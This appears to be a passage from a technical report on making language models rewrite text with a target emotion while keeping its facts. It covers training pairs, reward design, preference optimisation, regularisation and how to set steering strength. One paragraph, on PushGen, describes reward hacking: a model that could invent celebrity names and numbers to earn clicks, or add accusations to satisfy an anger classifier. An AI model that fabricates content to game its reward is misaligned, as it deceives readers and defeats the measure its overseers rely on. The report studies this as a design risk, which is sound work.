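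The training uses no separate loss for preserving meaning. The pairs define both the emotion and the content, so the model also learns any mistakes in them. Five language models wrote the pairs, and the researchers refined the prompts by reviewing outputs for consistency, fluency and emotion. The rewrites averaged about 20 words longer than the originals. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) also reports longer rewrites, because the model often added descriptive language even though it was told to preserve facts strictly. A translator trained on such pairs will learn to add descriptive language too.

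Xie and Agrawal (2023), in *Emotion and Sentiment Guided Paraphrasing*, instead took existing collections of paraphrases and labelled the emotion of each text in a pair. The two texts already match in meaning because they are paraphrases, but ordinary paraphrases probably seldom differ in emotion as much as a polite complaint and a furious one.

*Reading with Intent* tested its emotion-translator on 1,350 Reddit comments. The fine-tuned model changed each comment to another emotion and back, and three people compared the result with that of the same model without fine-tuning. They judged the fine-tuned version better at conveying the emotion and about equal or slightly better at keeping the facts. This comparison ranks the two outputs but doesn't establish that either is faithful. One comment that called a group "honestly a cult" and "incredibly scary" came back saying that its members were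 no longer human, lurked in the shadows and were "coming for us all".

People also thought the round-trip texts conveyed the emotion better than the original comments did. *Reading with Intent* counts this as a success, but a faithful round trip should restore the original intensity without exceeding it.

A more informative test of fidelity is whether a reader can still find an answer in the rewritten text. Four language models averaged 46.1% accuracy when answering questions from sarcastic but factually correct passages. Their accuracy rose to 48.9% when the emotion-translator first made the passages neutral, and to 47.9% when Llama did so without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about one point of the 2.8-point gain.

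### Rewarding emotion and content

Reinforcement learning can train a model to rewrite text without example rewrites to imitate. The model generates rewrites, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores, or rewards, act as auxiliary losses with the sign reversed and can come from any classifier or rule.

Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, trained a model to rewrite restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp at any level from one star to five. They first fine-tuned it on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, keeping only those to which a classifier gave the right number of stars. Then they applied reinforcement learning with the reward

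$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{sent}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{lex}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cons}}$$

$R_{\text{sent}}$ is the classifier's probability for the target level, and $R_{\text{lex}}$ measures how closely the word choice resembles that of real reviews at that level. $R_{\text{cons}}$, the content reward, is the average similarity between each token of the rewrite and its most similar source token.

The weights favour tone. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.70 to 0.95 adds 0.125 to the total reward, enough to offset a drop of 0.625 in the content reward. The content reward checks only that everything in the rewrite resembles something in the source, so it can detect additions but not omissions. "Please refund the £12 delivery fee" would score close to the maximum as a rewrite of the whole delivery message, even though it omits the date and the missing order. The evaluation has the same gap. It divides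 the word overlap by the length of the rewrite, so this shortened message would score a perfect 1.

| Model | Average error in stars | Overlap with the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one-line instruction | 0.306 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pairs | 0.223 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then all three rewards | 0.224 | 47.8 |

The last error differs from the printed 0.219, which was miscalculated. An average of 4.9374 stars misses a target of 5 by 0.0626, not 0.0374. With this corrected, reinforcement learning did not improve control of intensity, but it did bring the wording closer to the source. This may be because fine-tuning had already pushed the classifier's score near its limit, while the content reward had more room to improve.

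Even the gain over GPT-4o-mini is hard to interpret. That model received a one-line instruction, while the prompt used to generate the training pairs gave fuller guidance, including sample words for one-star and five-star reviews. The errors also compare the average star rating with the target, so an equal mix of one-star and five-star rewrites would count as perfectly neutral.

For this report, the larger problem is that the task itself changes claims. The prompt for the training pairs asked GPT-4o-mini to keep mentioning the food, service and atmosphere but to change what the review said about them, so a rewrite could turn good food into bad food. The change in meaning is greater in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), which trains a small model to rewrite sentences as sad and rewards similarity to a stronger model's version. One example given to the stronger model turns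 "I'm grateful for everything I have" into "I feel like I have nothing left". The small model would be rewarded for learning the same reversal.

A content reward can also be too strict. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite sentences so that they are harder to translate. In an early version, the reward increased with the similarity between the embeddings of the rewrite and the source. To avoid pushing the model to copy its input, the final version adds 0.5 if the similarity is at least 0.70 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. This threshold leaves room for a strong change of tone, but a rewrite with a changed date would easily pass it, since near-copies with a false fact scored 0.99 on average in Adeola's test.

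The method of combining rewards also affects the balance between emotion and fidelity. When *MORL-Prompt* (2024) optimised content, Shakespearean style and positive sentiment together, averaging the rewards gave the best mean but left the three unbalanced. A rewrite that scores 1.0 for emotion and 0.2 for content has the same average as one that scores 0.6 for both, but multiplying the scores ranks the second higher, at 0.36 against 0.20. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) adjusted the weights during training. This controlled combinations of styles better than fixed weights did, but their rewards measure style and don't compare a rewrite with its source.

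A model can also learn to exploit weaknesses in its reward. Training for *PushGen* (2025), a system that writes notifications for videos, was meant to reward texts that people click on. Readers click more often on celebrity names and specific numbers, so the model could raise its reward by inventing them. *PushGen* therefore kept supervised fine-tuning and used a separate model to choose among the outputs. Rewarding a model with an anger classifier would similarly encourage it to add accusations, which make a complaint sound angrier.

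### Preferring one candidate over another

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one better and one worse. Its loss, as given in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which uses it as one route to emotional text, is for each pair

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

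where $y^+$ is the better output, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the better text and halving that of the worse one lowers it to 0.63.

Kim built pairs of better and worse responses automatically. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a scorer rated each for valence and arousal. The better response in a pair was the one closer to a target point on those two scales. After training, the average distance to the target was 0.092, a third less than the 0.138 reached with an instruction. The improvement also appeared on a second scorer not used in training. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge did not change, but a language model rated the responses as less relevant to their prompts, at 3.11 against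 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. The pairs were not chosen for relevance, and keeping the trained model close to the original did not fully preserve it.

Kim and Khalid then tested whether the trained model's output reaches the target emotion. They varied the requested valence from −1 to 1 and measured the slope of the response, which would be 1 if the output matched every request. The slope was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. The correlation between requested and achieved valence was 0.94, so the model shifted valence in the right direction but by much less than requested.

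Kim and Khalid's explanation is that training can only select from what the model has already written. Even the most extreme candidates had an average valence of only 0.22 in either direction. Spreading the targets evenly and sampling 16 candidates at a higher temperature raised the slope for valence to 0.40, but the slope for arousal stayed at 0.14 and varied widely between runs. Kim and Khalid changed several settings at once and used no human raters, so the cause isn't certain.

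Neither study generated rewrites. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a model that performs a task from cognitive therapy. It rewrites people's explanations of bad events, for instance by attributing an event to a difficult situation rather than to the person's own worth. The data separate each event from its explanation. A judge model scores candidate rewrites for coherence and the change in explanation, among other things, and the best and worst candidates become the preferred and rejected examples for training.

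The same approach would suit emotional rewriting. One could generate many rewrites, discard any that fail a check against the fact list, and rank the rest by emotional intensity. Because the check happens before training, it can be as slow and exact as necessary. A higher sampling temperature would produce more intense candidates, but probably also more factual errors.

### Removing the emotion before comparing meaning

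The meaning loss in the steering module compares whole hidden states, so it penalises the intended emotion along with any damage to the meaning. *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, from the same group, offers a more precise alternative called emotional regularisation. The aim is for a model to answer a question equally well whatever the tone of the passage. In training, each question appears with two emotional versions of its passage, written by the emotion-translator.

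At each layer, the method subtracts the average hidden state $\mu$ and removes everything that lies in the emotional subspace:

$$\tilde h = (I - VV^\top)(h - \mu)$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions of the subspace, found by the decomposition described earlier. For two versions $m$ and $n$ of a passage, the method then penalises differences in what remains:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\|\tilde h_m - \tilde h_n\|^2}{\|\tilde h_m\|^2 + \|\tilde h_n\|^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad L_{\cos} = 1 - \cos(\tilde h_m, \tilde h_n)$$

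The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Averaged over layers, passage tokens and pairs of versions, the penalties join the loss for answering the question:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,(\alpha L_{\text{rel}} + \beta L_{\cos})$$

where $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

Suppose the emotional subspace is the first of three coordinates, and after centring the neutral version has the state (1, 4, 3) and the angry one (5, 3, 4). Removing the first coordinate leaves (4, 3) and (3, 4), for which the cosine and relative penalties are both 0.04. Neither penalty would change if the anger coordinate were 50 instead of 5, so neither limits emotional intensity. The two penalties are equal when the remaining vectors have the same length, but can differ otherwise. For example, (4, 3) and (8, 6) point in the same direction, so their cosine penalty is 0, but their relative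 penalty is 25/125, or 0.2.

Applied to rewriting, this would define fidelity as no change outside the emotional subspace. The formulas compare tokens at the same position, but a rewrite that adds "still" shifts every later word, so they would compare the date in one version with a different word in the other. Comparing averages over each text, or matching up the tokens for dates, names and amounts, would avoid this. The penalty also doesn't cover changes to facts that lie inside the subspace. In the tweet about the long line, the writer's statement that they didn't feel impatient is a fact about emotion, so reversing it might not increase the penalty.

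### Evidence from AURA-QA and other reading tests

*Emotion is Not Just a Label* introduces AURA-QA, which tests reading comprehension across emotions with 14,400 questions about passages from old books, 1,600 for each of nine categories, including neutral. Three language models had to give each passage the same emotion label. The same models wrote the questions, and a question was kept only if the model that wrote it could answer it and a smaller model from the same family could not.

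Without training on these questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% correctly for neutral passages, 31% for angry ones, and between 34% and 39% for the other categories. Tone may be only part of the reason, because the passages also differ in length and describe different events. Neutral passages average 177 words, above the stated cap of 150, while the other categories average between 44 and 77. When people answered a sample of the questions, they matched the official answers 47% of the time for neutral passages and 37% for angry ones, so the angry questions seem to be harder for people too.

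The training experiments are a fairer test of the loss. The researchers fine-tuned three models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with neutral passages, and tested them on four datasets. Compared with plain fine-tuning, emotional rewrites plus the regularisation loss raised accuracy by an average of 3.03 points. The rewrites alone lowered it by 0.48 points, so adding the loss improved accuracy by about 3.5 points.

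Training and testing on AURA-QA went differently. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training on AURA-QA | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 49.9 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Emotional rewrites | 36.2 | 44.2 | 39.2 |
| Emotional rewrites and regularisation | 44.6 | 43.5 | 42.6 |

On this dataset, all three models did worse with regularisation than with plain fine-tuning, although regularisation improved them on each of the other three. Performance fell when the models were trained on the rewrites, and regularisation recovered only part of that drop in two of the models. One possible cause is that the emotion-translator dropped or replaced the answers, which are one to three words long, so the models were trained on questions the passages no longer answered. Checking whether the rewritten passages still contain the answers would be a simple test of the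 translator's fidelity, but no one has done this.

The choice of emotions also matters. When Llama was trained on one pair of emotions at a time, accuracy varied between pairs by 7 to 13 points, depending on the dataset, and no pair was best on every dataset. A loss for rewriting would probably need many pairs, or tuning for each kind of text.

### What each approach costs

| Where the loss acts | Preparation | Extra work while writing | Changing the target emotion |
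|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Train a one-layer classifier | 3 to 10 forward and backward rounds per token | Swap the classifier |
| Steering module | Find the subspace, choose layers, train a small network | A small calculation at each chosen layer | Train another module |
| Model weights | Collect pairs or score candidates, then fine-tune | None | Name it in the prompt, if training covered it |

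Most of the fine-tuning described here uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. Kim and Khalid's version adds about 14 million weights to a model of 8 billion. A steering module that works in 40 directions has only 1,640 weights at each place where it acts. Training the module doesn't take proportionally less compute, because every step still runs the whole model forwards and sends the gradient back through it.

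Fine-tuning now takes little computing time. In Kim's experiment, training the scorer, generating candidates for 8,062 prompts and fine-tuning took about two hours in total on one GPU. Kim had no facts to preserve, but for rewrites someone must also check the training pairs, which is likely to take far longer than the training.

Choosing the best of several samples needs no access to the model's internals, so it works even with commercial models that only return text, but it takes more compute as the number of samples grows. The other approaches all require a model whose weights are available. One can switch off a decoding method or module, or detach a LoRA addition, but an active LoRA addition affects everything the model writes, including answers unrelated to rewriting. This is a particular concern with models fine-tuned for warmth, which can become less reliable.

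## Setting the steering strength

The steering strength, or how much of the emotion vector is added, must be high enough to change the tone but low enough to preserve the content. The right strength differs between emotions, models and methods, so the only safe way to find it is to test several values on the kind of text the system will rewrite.

### How readers rated eight strengths

The human ratings that Diallo and colleagues collected for free responses are the most detailed evidence of what people notice. The table shows the average rating of the target emotion at each strength, from 0 to 7, and the comprehensibility of the texts for three of the emotions.

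| Strength | Disgust | Fear | Anger | Joy | Sadness | Clarity of disgust texts | Clarity of fear texts | Clarity of anger texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 2.57 | 1.35 | 5.83 | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 3.46 | 1.34 | 5.86 | 5.78 | 5.90 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 1.97 | 3.57 | 1.96 | 5.87 | 5.84 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 1.63 | 3.81 | 2.30 | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.66 |
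| 0.20 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 2.34 | 4.11 | 2.92 | 4.97 | 5.43 | 5.58 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 2.95 | 4.28 | 3.23 | 4.66 | 5.22 | 5.16 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 3.36 | 4.63 | 3.68 | 3.47 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.10 | 3.83 | 3.54 | 2.77 | 4.11 | 4.10 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15. Comprehensibility hardly changes up to that point, but disgust and fear have made only about a third of their eventual gain. Raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.25 adds 2.56 points of disgust and lowers clarity by 1.04 points. Going on to 0.35 is a poor trade because it adds only 0.32 points of disgust and lowers clarity by another 1.89.

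Anger, joy and sadness peak at 0.30 and then decline. The smaller dips, such as anger's between 0.10 and 0.15, may be noise, because each average covers only 19 texts, one per prompt.

Surprise fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength, while text quality fell about as steeply as it did for disgust. The vector was therefore changing the text, but not towards surprise, and a higher strength would not have helped.

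Clarity is also a lenient limit on steering strength for rewrites. The angry account of the 1980s family was produced at a strength of 0.20, where the average clarity of angry texts had fallen only from 5.91 to 5.58. This suggests that steering can change a text's content well before readers find it hard to follow.

### The effect of the strength and the effect of the target

The abstract of the same paper reports that moderate strengths of about 0.15 amplify the target emotions, and gives an effect size of 0.616 for disgust. This figure is a partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside the variation due to other factors. The factor here is the target emotion, not the steering strength, so the figure measures how much a text's disgust rating depends on which emotion the researchers steered it towards, over all eight strengths together.

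The corresponding figure for strength is 0.291. For fear, the figures are 0.540 for the target and 0.113 for strength. For joy, they are 0.618 and 0.223.

Even the figure of 0.291 averages over texts steered towards all six emotions, so it doesn't measure the effect of strengthening the disgust vector on the texts steered with it. Across all the texts, the mean disgust rating rose from 0.73 without steering to 1.68 at a strength of 0.25. In the texts steered towards disgust, it rose from 0.75 to 4.54. The ratings are therefore a better guide than the effect sizes for choosing a strength.

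For comprehensibility the order is reversed, and steering strength (0.488) matters more than the target emotion (0.346).

### Why the response is S-shaped

The disgust ratings barely move at first, climb quickly between 0.10 and 0.25, and then level off. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this S-shape for a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of words.

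The delivery message shows where it comes from. Suppose again that "unacceptable" has a 10% chance of following "This delay is", and that steering raises the score of that word alone:

| Push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unacceptable" | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 98% |

A given increase in steering strength changes a word's probability most when the word and its alternatives are about equally likely. This may be why joy responded at the lowest strength and disgust did not. Readers already found some joy in the unsteered texts, so joy started closer to that point.

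The theory also covers the cost. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it as the increase in cross-entropy, the ordinary language-modelling loss, on normal text. Near zero, the increase is

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\overline{\text{Var}(M)}$$

where $M$ is the amount by which one unit of steering changes each word's score, and the bar denotes an average over contexts. This is the same half-variance that Entesari and colleagues use as a training penalty. Because the strength is squared, doubling it roughly quadruples the cost. In the example, a push of 1 gains 13 percentage points for "unacceptable" and raises the loss by 0.06. A push of 2 gains 35 points and raises the loss by 0.29. The first bit of steering is thus the cheapest.

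At very high steering strengths, the damage levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Models rescale their hidden states before scoring words, so a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else in them. In a rewriting task, the prompt contains the source text, so the source no longer influences the rewrite.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy and depression. The loss was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model. Another language model judged whether each text contained the concept, answering only yes or no. The share of yes answers mostly followed an S-curve, except where punctuation marks became the most likely next token and the text broke down. This curve shows how often the concept appears, not how intense it is.

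### What each gain costs in similarity

Yong and colleagues also studied free responses, measuring both emotion and content. GPT-4o scored the emotion from 0 to 100, and an encoder measured how similar each steered response was to an unsteered one. The last column divides the increase in emotion score from the previous row by the drop in similarity.

| Strength, Qwen2.5-7B | Emotion | Embedding similarity | Consistency, rated by GPT-4o | Emotion gained per 0.01 of similarity lost |
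|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.54 | 1.000 | 100.0 | – |
| 5 | 72.50 | 0.918 | 90.6 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 76.19 | 0.887 | 86.9 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 84.19 | 0.801 | 76.8 | 0.93 |

The weakest steering appears to lose the most similarity per point of emotion gained, with a drop of 0.082 for under 3 points. This contradicts the theory, probably because of how the first row was measured. Its similarity is 1.000 because it compares the unsteered text with itself rather than with a second unsteered response.

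If two unsteered responses had an average similarity of 0.93, an invented but plausible figure, the first step would lower similarity by only 0.012. It would add 2.5 points of emotion per 0.01 of similarity lost, instead of 0.36, so the weakest steering would offer the best trade-off after all. GPT-4o's consistency ratings have the same flaw because they also start from a perfect score.

The later steps don't depend on this baseline. Between them the rate falls only from 1.19 to 0.93, so there is no sign of a sudden deterioration up to a strength of 50. But there are no measurements between 10 and 50, so the averages could hide one in that range. Similarity is also a weak test of whether a rewrite keeps the facts, so the table is enough to rule out some strengths but not to confirm that any of them preserves the facts.

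### Counting lost words in a speech model

Speech offers a cleaner measurement. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, asked models to repeat a neutral recording in another emotion without changing the words. The models produce text alongside the audio, so the researchers could compare that text with the original transcript. Their measure is the word error rate:

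$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{deleted} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words in the original}}$$

If the original is "My order has not arrived" and the model produces "I am so angry that my order has not arrived", it has inserted five words into a five-word sentence, so the error rate is 100%. More insertions can push the rate above 100%.

Zhao and colleagues selected the 0.5% of neurons most specific to an emotion and multiplied their activity by one plus the steering strength, instead of adding a vector. These results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B are percentage-point gains in the share of recordings that each of two automatic judges assigned to the target emotion.

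| Strength | Gain, speech classifier | Gain, larger audio model | Word error rate | Naturalness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 19.00% | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 19.33% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 20.67% | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | 4.27 | 3.60 | 29.65% | 3.99 |
| 2.0 | 8.89 | 20.67 | 203.65% | 3.91 |

At a strength of 2.0, the model makes about two errors for every word of the original, but the automatic naturalness score drops by less than 0.1 points. Someone who tuned the strength using only emotion and naturalness scores would therefore choose 2.0, the worst setting in the table.

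The unsteered model is a fair baseline because the comparison is with the source, not the model's own output. The emotion gained per extra point of word error falls as strength increases. According to the speech classifier, the gain is 0.91 points between strengths 0.3 and 0.5, 0.25 points between 0.5 and 1.0, and 0.03 points above 1.0. The smallest gain is doubtful, since amplifying randomly chosen neurons at strength 1.0 also added 0.52 points of emotion.

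How much content is lost at a given strength depends partly on the examples used to select the neurons. Zhao and colleagues first used conversions that an automatic judge had accepted as successful. At a strength of 1.0, the word error rate rose by 10.65 points over the baseline, and the emotion gain was 4.27. When people judged the conversions instead, the rise in word error rate fell to 5.56 points, while the emotion gain fell only to 3.15.

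Word error rate can't score an emotional rewrite directly, because a good rewrite changes many words. Counting errors the same way would work for a list of facts, where every substitution, omission or invented detail is an error.

### Why one strength doesn't suit every emotion

Yong and colleagues describe a clear, steady rise in emotion with strength. The averages do rise, but individual emotions behave very differently:

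| Emotion score | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.50 | 71.92 | 83.42 | 83.57 |
| Disgust, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.69 | 55.26 | 55.52 | 77.75 |
| Fear, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.80 | 83.40 | 83.38 | 86.37 |
| Disgust, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.33 | 61.60 | 54.21 | 63.08 |
| Trust, Qwen2.5-70B | 76.95 | 77.10 | 78.05 | 76.85 |

In the smaller Qwen model, a strength of 10 achieves 99% of the total gain for anticipation and 4% of the gain for disgust. Raising the strength above 10 for anticipation therefore risks altering the content while adding almost no emotional intensity. In the larger Qwen model, the trust score ends slightly below where it started. Llama's disgust score drops by 7 points, which is harder to explain because each score averages 400 responses, far too many for a few odd texts to cause such a drop.

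Steering also harms coherence more for some emotions than for others. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, three raters gave texts steered towards joy an average coherence score of 8.45 out of 10. Texts steered towards anger scored 2.43 and contained a lot of profanity. A strength tuned on joyful texts could therefore make angry ones incoherent.

### Choosing a strength under a fidelity floor

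A workable procedure is to decide how much fidelity the rewrites must keep, and then look for the most emotion available within that limit:

1. Set a floor for fidelity before looking at any emotion scores. Unsteered rewrites of the same texts show what the model can manage.
2. For each emotion, generate rewrites at a range of strengths, including zero.
3. Discard every strength that falls below the floor. Of those left, keep the one with the highest emotion score, which need not be the highest strength.
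4. Check the chosen strength on texts that played no part in choosing it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a similar two-step rule. They first find the strength at which the model clearly breaks down, then choose the lower strength that expresses the concept most without losing more than a set amount of quality. The breakdown point is quick to find by steering the model on several unrelated sources and checking whether its next-word probabilities become the same for all of them. Finding it first avoids running slower fact checks at strengths where the model has already broken down.

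A similarity floor of 0.85 selects a strength of 10 on the Qwen2.5-7B averages and rules out 50, where similarity is 0.801. The emotion score at 10 is 76.19, a gain 45% as large as the one at 50. If similarity fell linearly between 10 and 50, it would reach the floor at about 27, so a second round could test 15, 20 and 25. The choice is sensitive to the floor, since 0.90 would select 5 and 0.80 would allow 50.

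The human ratings from Diallo and colleagues show why each emotion needs its own search. With a comprehensibility floor of 5.0, the search selects strengths of 0.15 for disgust, 0.25 for fear and 0.30 for anger. Using 0.15 for all three would lower the fear rating from 4.03 to 2.17 and the anger rating from 3.36 to 1.63. At a strength of 0.20, comprehensibility for disgust is only 0.03 points below the floor, which is well within the noise, and the disgust rating would be 3.21 instead of 1.98. Such a small gap justifies collecting more ratings, but not lowering the floor afterwards.

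For actual rewrites, the floor should be a share of facts kept, which requires more data than one might expect. Suppose the true share is 95%. The standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent facts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}$$

With 100 facts, the standard error of a 95% retention rate is 2.2 percentage points, so a test can't reliably distinguish 95% from 92%. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 475 facts. Facts from the same text tend to be kept or lost together, so many short sources are better than a few long ones.

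Step 4 matters because a strength whose true rate is just below the floor can pass by chance, and the more strengths someone tries, the more likely this is. If the chosen strength fails on the new texts, the next lower strength needs to be tested on another set of new texts.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, used a fixed budget of this kind to compare methods for making text less toxic. They ran each method at the strength that worked best without raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by more than 3%. This is fairer than comparing two methods at the same nominal strength, which may be mild for one and extreme for the other. They also plotted each method's results across its range of strengths, so that their conclusion would not depend on the budget they chose.

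### Why strengths don't transfer between methods

Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of 0.15, while Yong and colleagues go up to 50. These values aren't comparable, because the strength is only one of several things that determine how far a hidden state moves.

The effect of a strength setting depends most obviously on the length of the vector. Yong and colleagues scale their vector to length 1, so a strength of 10 adds a vector of length 10. Diallo and colleagues use the raw difference between two averages. If that difference has a length of 20, a strength of 0.15 adds a vector of length 3. Raw differences can also vary in length between emotions, so the same setting can push some emotions harder than others.

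The length of the hidden state matters too. Adding a vector of length 10 to a hidden state of length 20 changes it drastically, but the same vector hardly affects one of length 500. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the current hidden state's length:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

If the vector is perpendicular to the hidden state, a strength of 0.1 turns the hidden state by about 6 degrees, 0.5 by about 27 degrees and 1 by 45 degrees, regardless of the model or layer.

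The same angle can still have different effects at different layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the steering force grows with the typical length of the hidden states at a layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, that length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, which is close to the output. The same settings therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. This may be because much of the extra length has little to do with the next word, which would make length a poor guide to how much force to apply.

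The effect also depends on how many layers are steered, because additions at successive layers accumulate. Diallo and colleagues, whose earlier work steered only three layers, warn that their values apply only to steering at every layer. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses the number of steered layers as a control. Instead of adding a vector, its method scales part of the model's attention mechanism, the step that draws on earlier tokens. Increasing the scaling factor had nearly its full effect almost at once, while steering more layers changed the hidden states gradually. For a method with a similarly abrupt response, adding layers one at a time might give finer control of intensity than adjusting the strength. However, the paper measured only the size of the internal change, not the emotion in the text.

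Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the vector throughout the prompt, which in a rewriting task would include the source text. A strength chosen for steering only the generated tokens may be too high for steering the prompt.

### Adapting the strength to each text

Even within one method and one emotion, the best strength varies from text to text. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* provides evidence from a task in which a model rewrites online posts in the style of another author. The match with the target style peaked at a fixed strength of about 0.5, similarity to the source fell sharply above that strength, and no fixed strength did well on both measures.

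The remedy was to set the strength separately for each text. The program starts from a value that generally works and raises it until the output fails, then steps back. If the starting value already fails, the program lowers it until the output recovers. This search matched the best style score of any fixed strength, 0.48, while keeping the similarity to the source at 0.69.

A rewrite fails in this search if it repeats its own ending or runs on without finishing, so one with the wrong date would pass. For emotional rewriting, a lost fact could also count as a failure. The search would then stop at the strongest version that still contains the date, the £12 and the request. This would require several rewrites and several fact checks for every source.

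Yong and colleagues avoid the search, because their adapter predicts the strength from the scenario $c$:

$$h' = h + \lambda_c\,\|h\|\,v$$

The adapter is a two-layer network that outputs $\lambda_c$. It is trained to bring the steered hidden states close to those of emotional responses.

The adapter was tested on 500 questions from a Chinese collection of counselling dialogues. In this test it also chose the emotion, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

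| Model | Emotional richness | Completeness | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 66.13 | 85.04 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | 78.79 | 84.54 | 81.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 58.33 | 76.24 | 75.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive | 69.71 | 76.20 | 76.77 |

Emotional richness rose by about 19% in both models, and the steered Qwen model matched the score of 78.75 achieved by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model. Completeness barely changed, but it measures only whether an answer covers the client's concerns, so the advice itself could still differ substantially. The comparison also lacks a version steered at a fixed strength, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting the strength rather than from steering itself.

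### Changing the strength from word to word

A rewrite needs emotion in some places and accuracy in others, so the ideal strength would change within a sentence. The method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues does this with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the change at each token:

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

When the steering adds a vector, a simple classifier at each layer computes $g$ from the current hidden state. The classifier is trained on only 32 toxic sentences, where steering should act, and 32 harmless ones, where it shouldn't.

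Within the quality budget described above, ordinary vector steering reduced the toxicity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate reduced it to 9.8%. The gate helped because it left harmless passages almost unchanged, which allowed stronger steering elsewhere.

Nobody has tested the gate on emotional rewriting. One could train it to steer strongly at neutral wording and weakly at dates, names and amounts. With a strength of 10, a gate of 0.9 after "This delay is" would give an effective strength of 9, and a gate of 0.05 after "due on" would give 0.5. But the original classifier learns from averages over whole sentences, so it would probably need examples labelled token by token to tell these positions apart.

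*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several simpler rules. One steers only the first few tokens, on the assumption that the opening will set the tone. Others reduce the strength to zero, either linearly or exponentially. These schedules protect facts late in the text better than early ones. If the strength falls linearly over 20 tokens, the model writes the "3" of "3 March" at about three quarters of the starting strength and the "12" of "£12" at about a fifth.

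Another rule, dynamic activation composition, compares the next-word probabilities at each token with and without a trial push, and steers weakly where the push changes them little. In the delivery example, a push of 2 changes the probabilities far more after "This delay is" than after "due on", so the rule would add emotion to the complaint and barely affect the date. The trial push has to stay moderate. A push of 7 is enough to change the date, so a trial that large would make the rule steer strongly where a mistake does the most harm.

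## What too much steering does to fluency, reasoning and conduct

Beyond a certain strength, steering adds little emotion and mostly damages the text. The wording becomes repetitive, details depart from the original, and eventually the text stops making sense. Steering can also change how well a model reasons and how it acts, sometimes while its text stays fluent and shows no emotion.

### Why strong steering breaks text

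A model's later layers learned to process the hidden states that ordinary text produces. Adding a long enough steering vector pushes a hidden state outside the range of these states, where training did not determine what the later layers should do. Researchers call this range the manifold and describe a state outside it as off-manifold.

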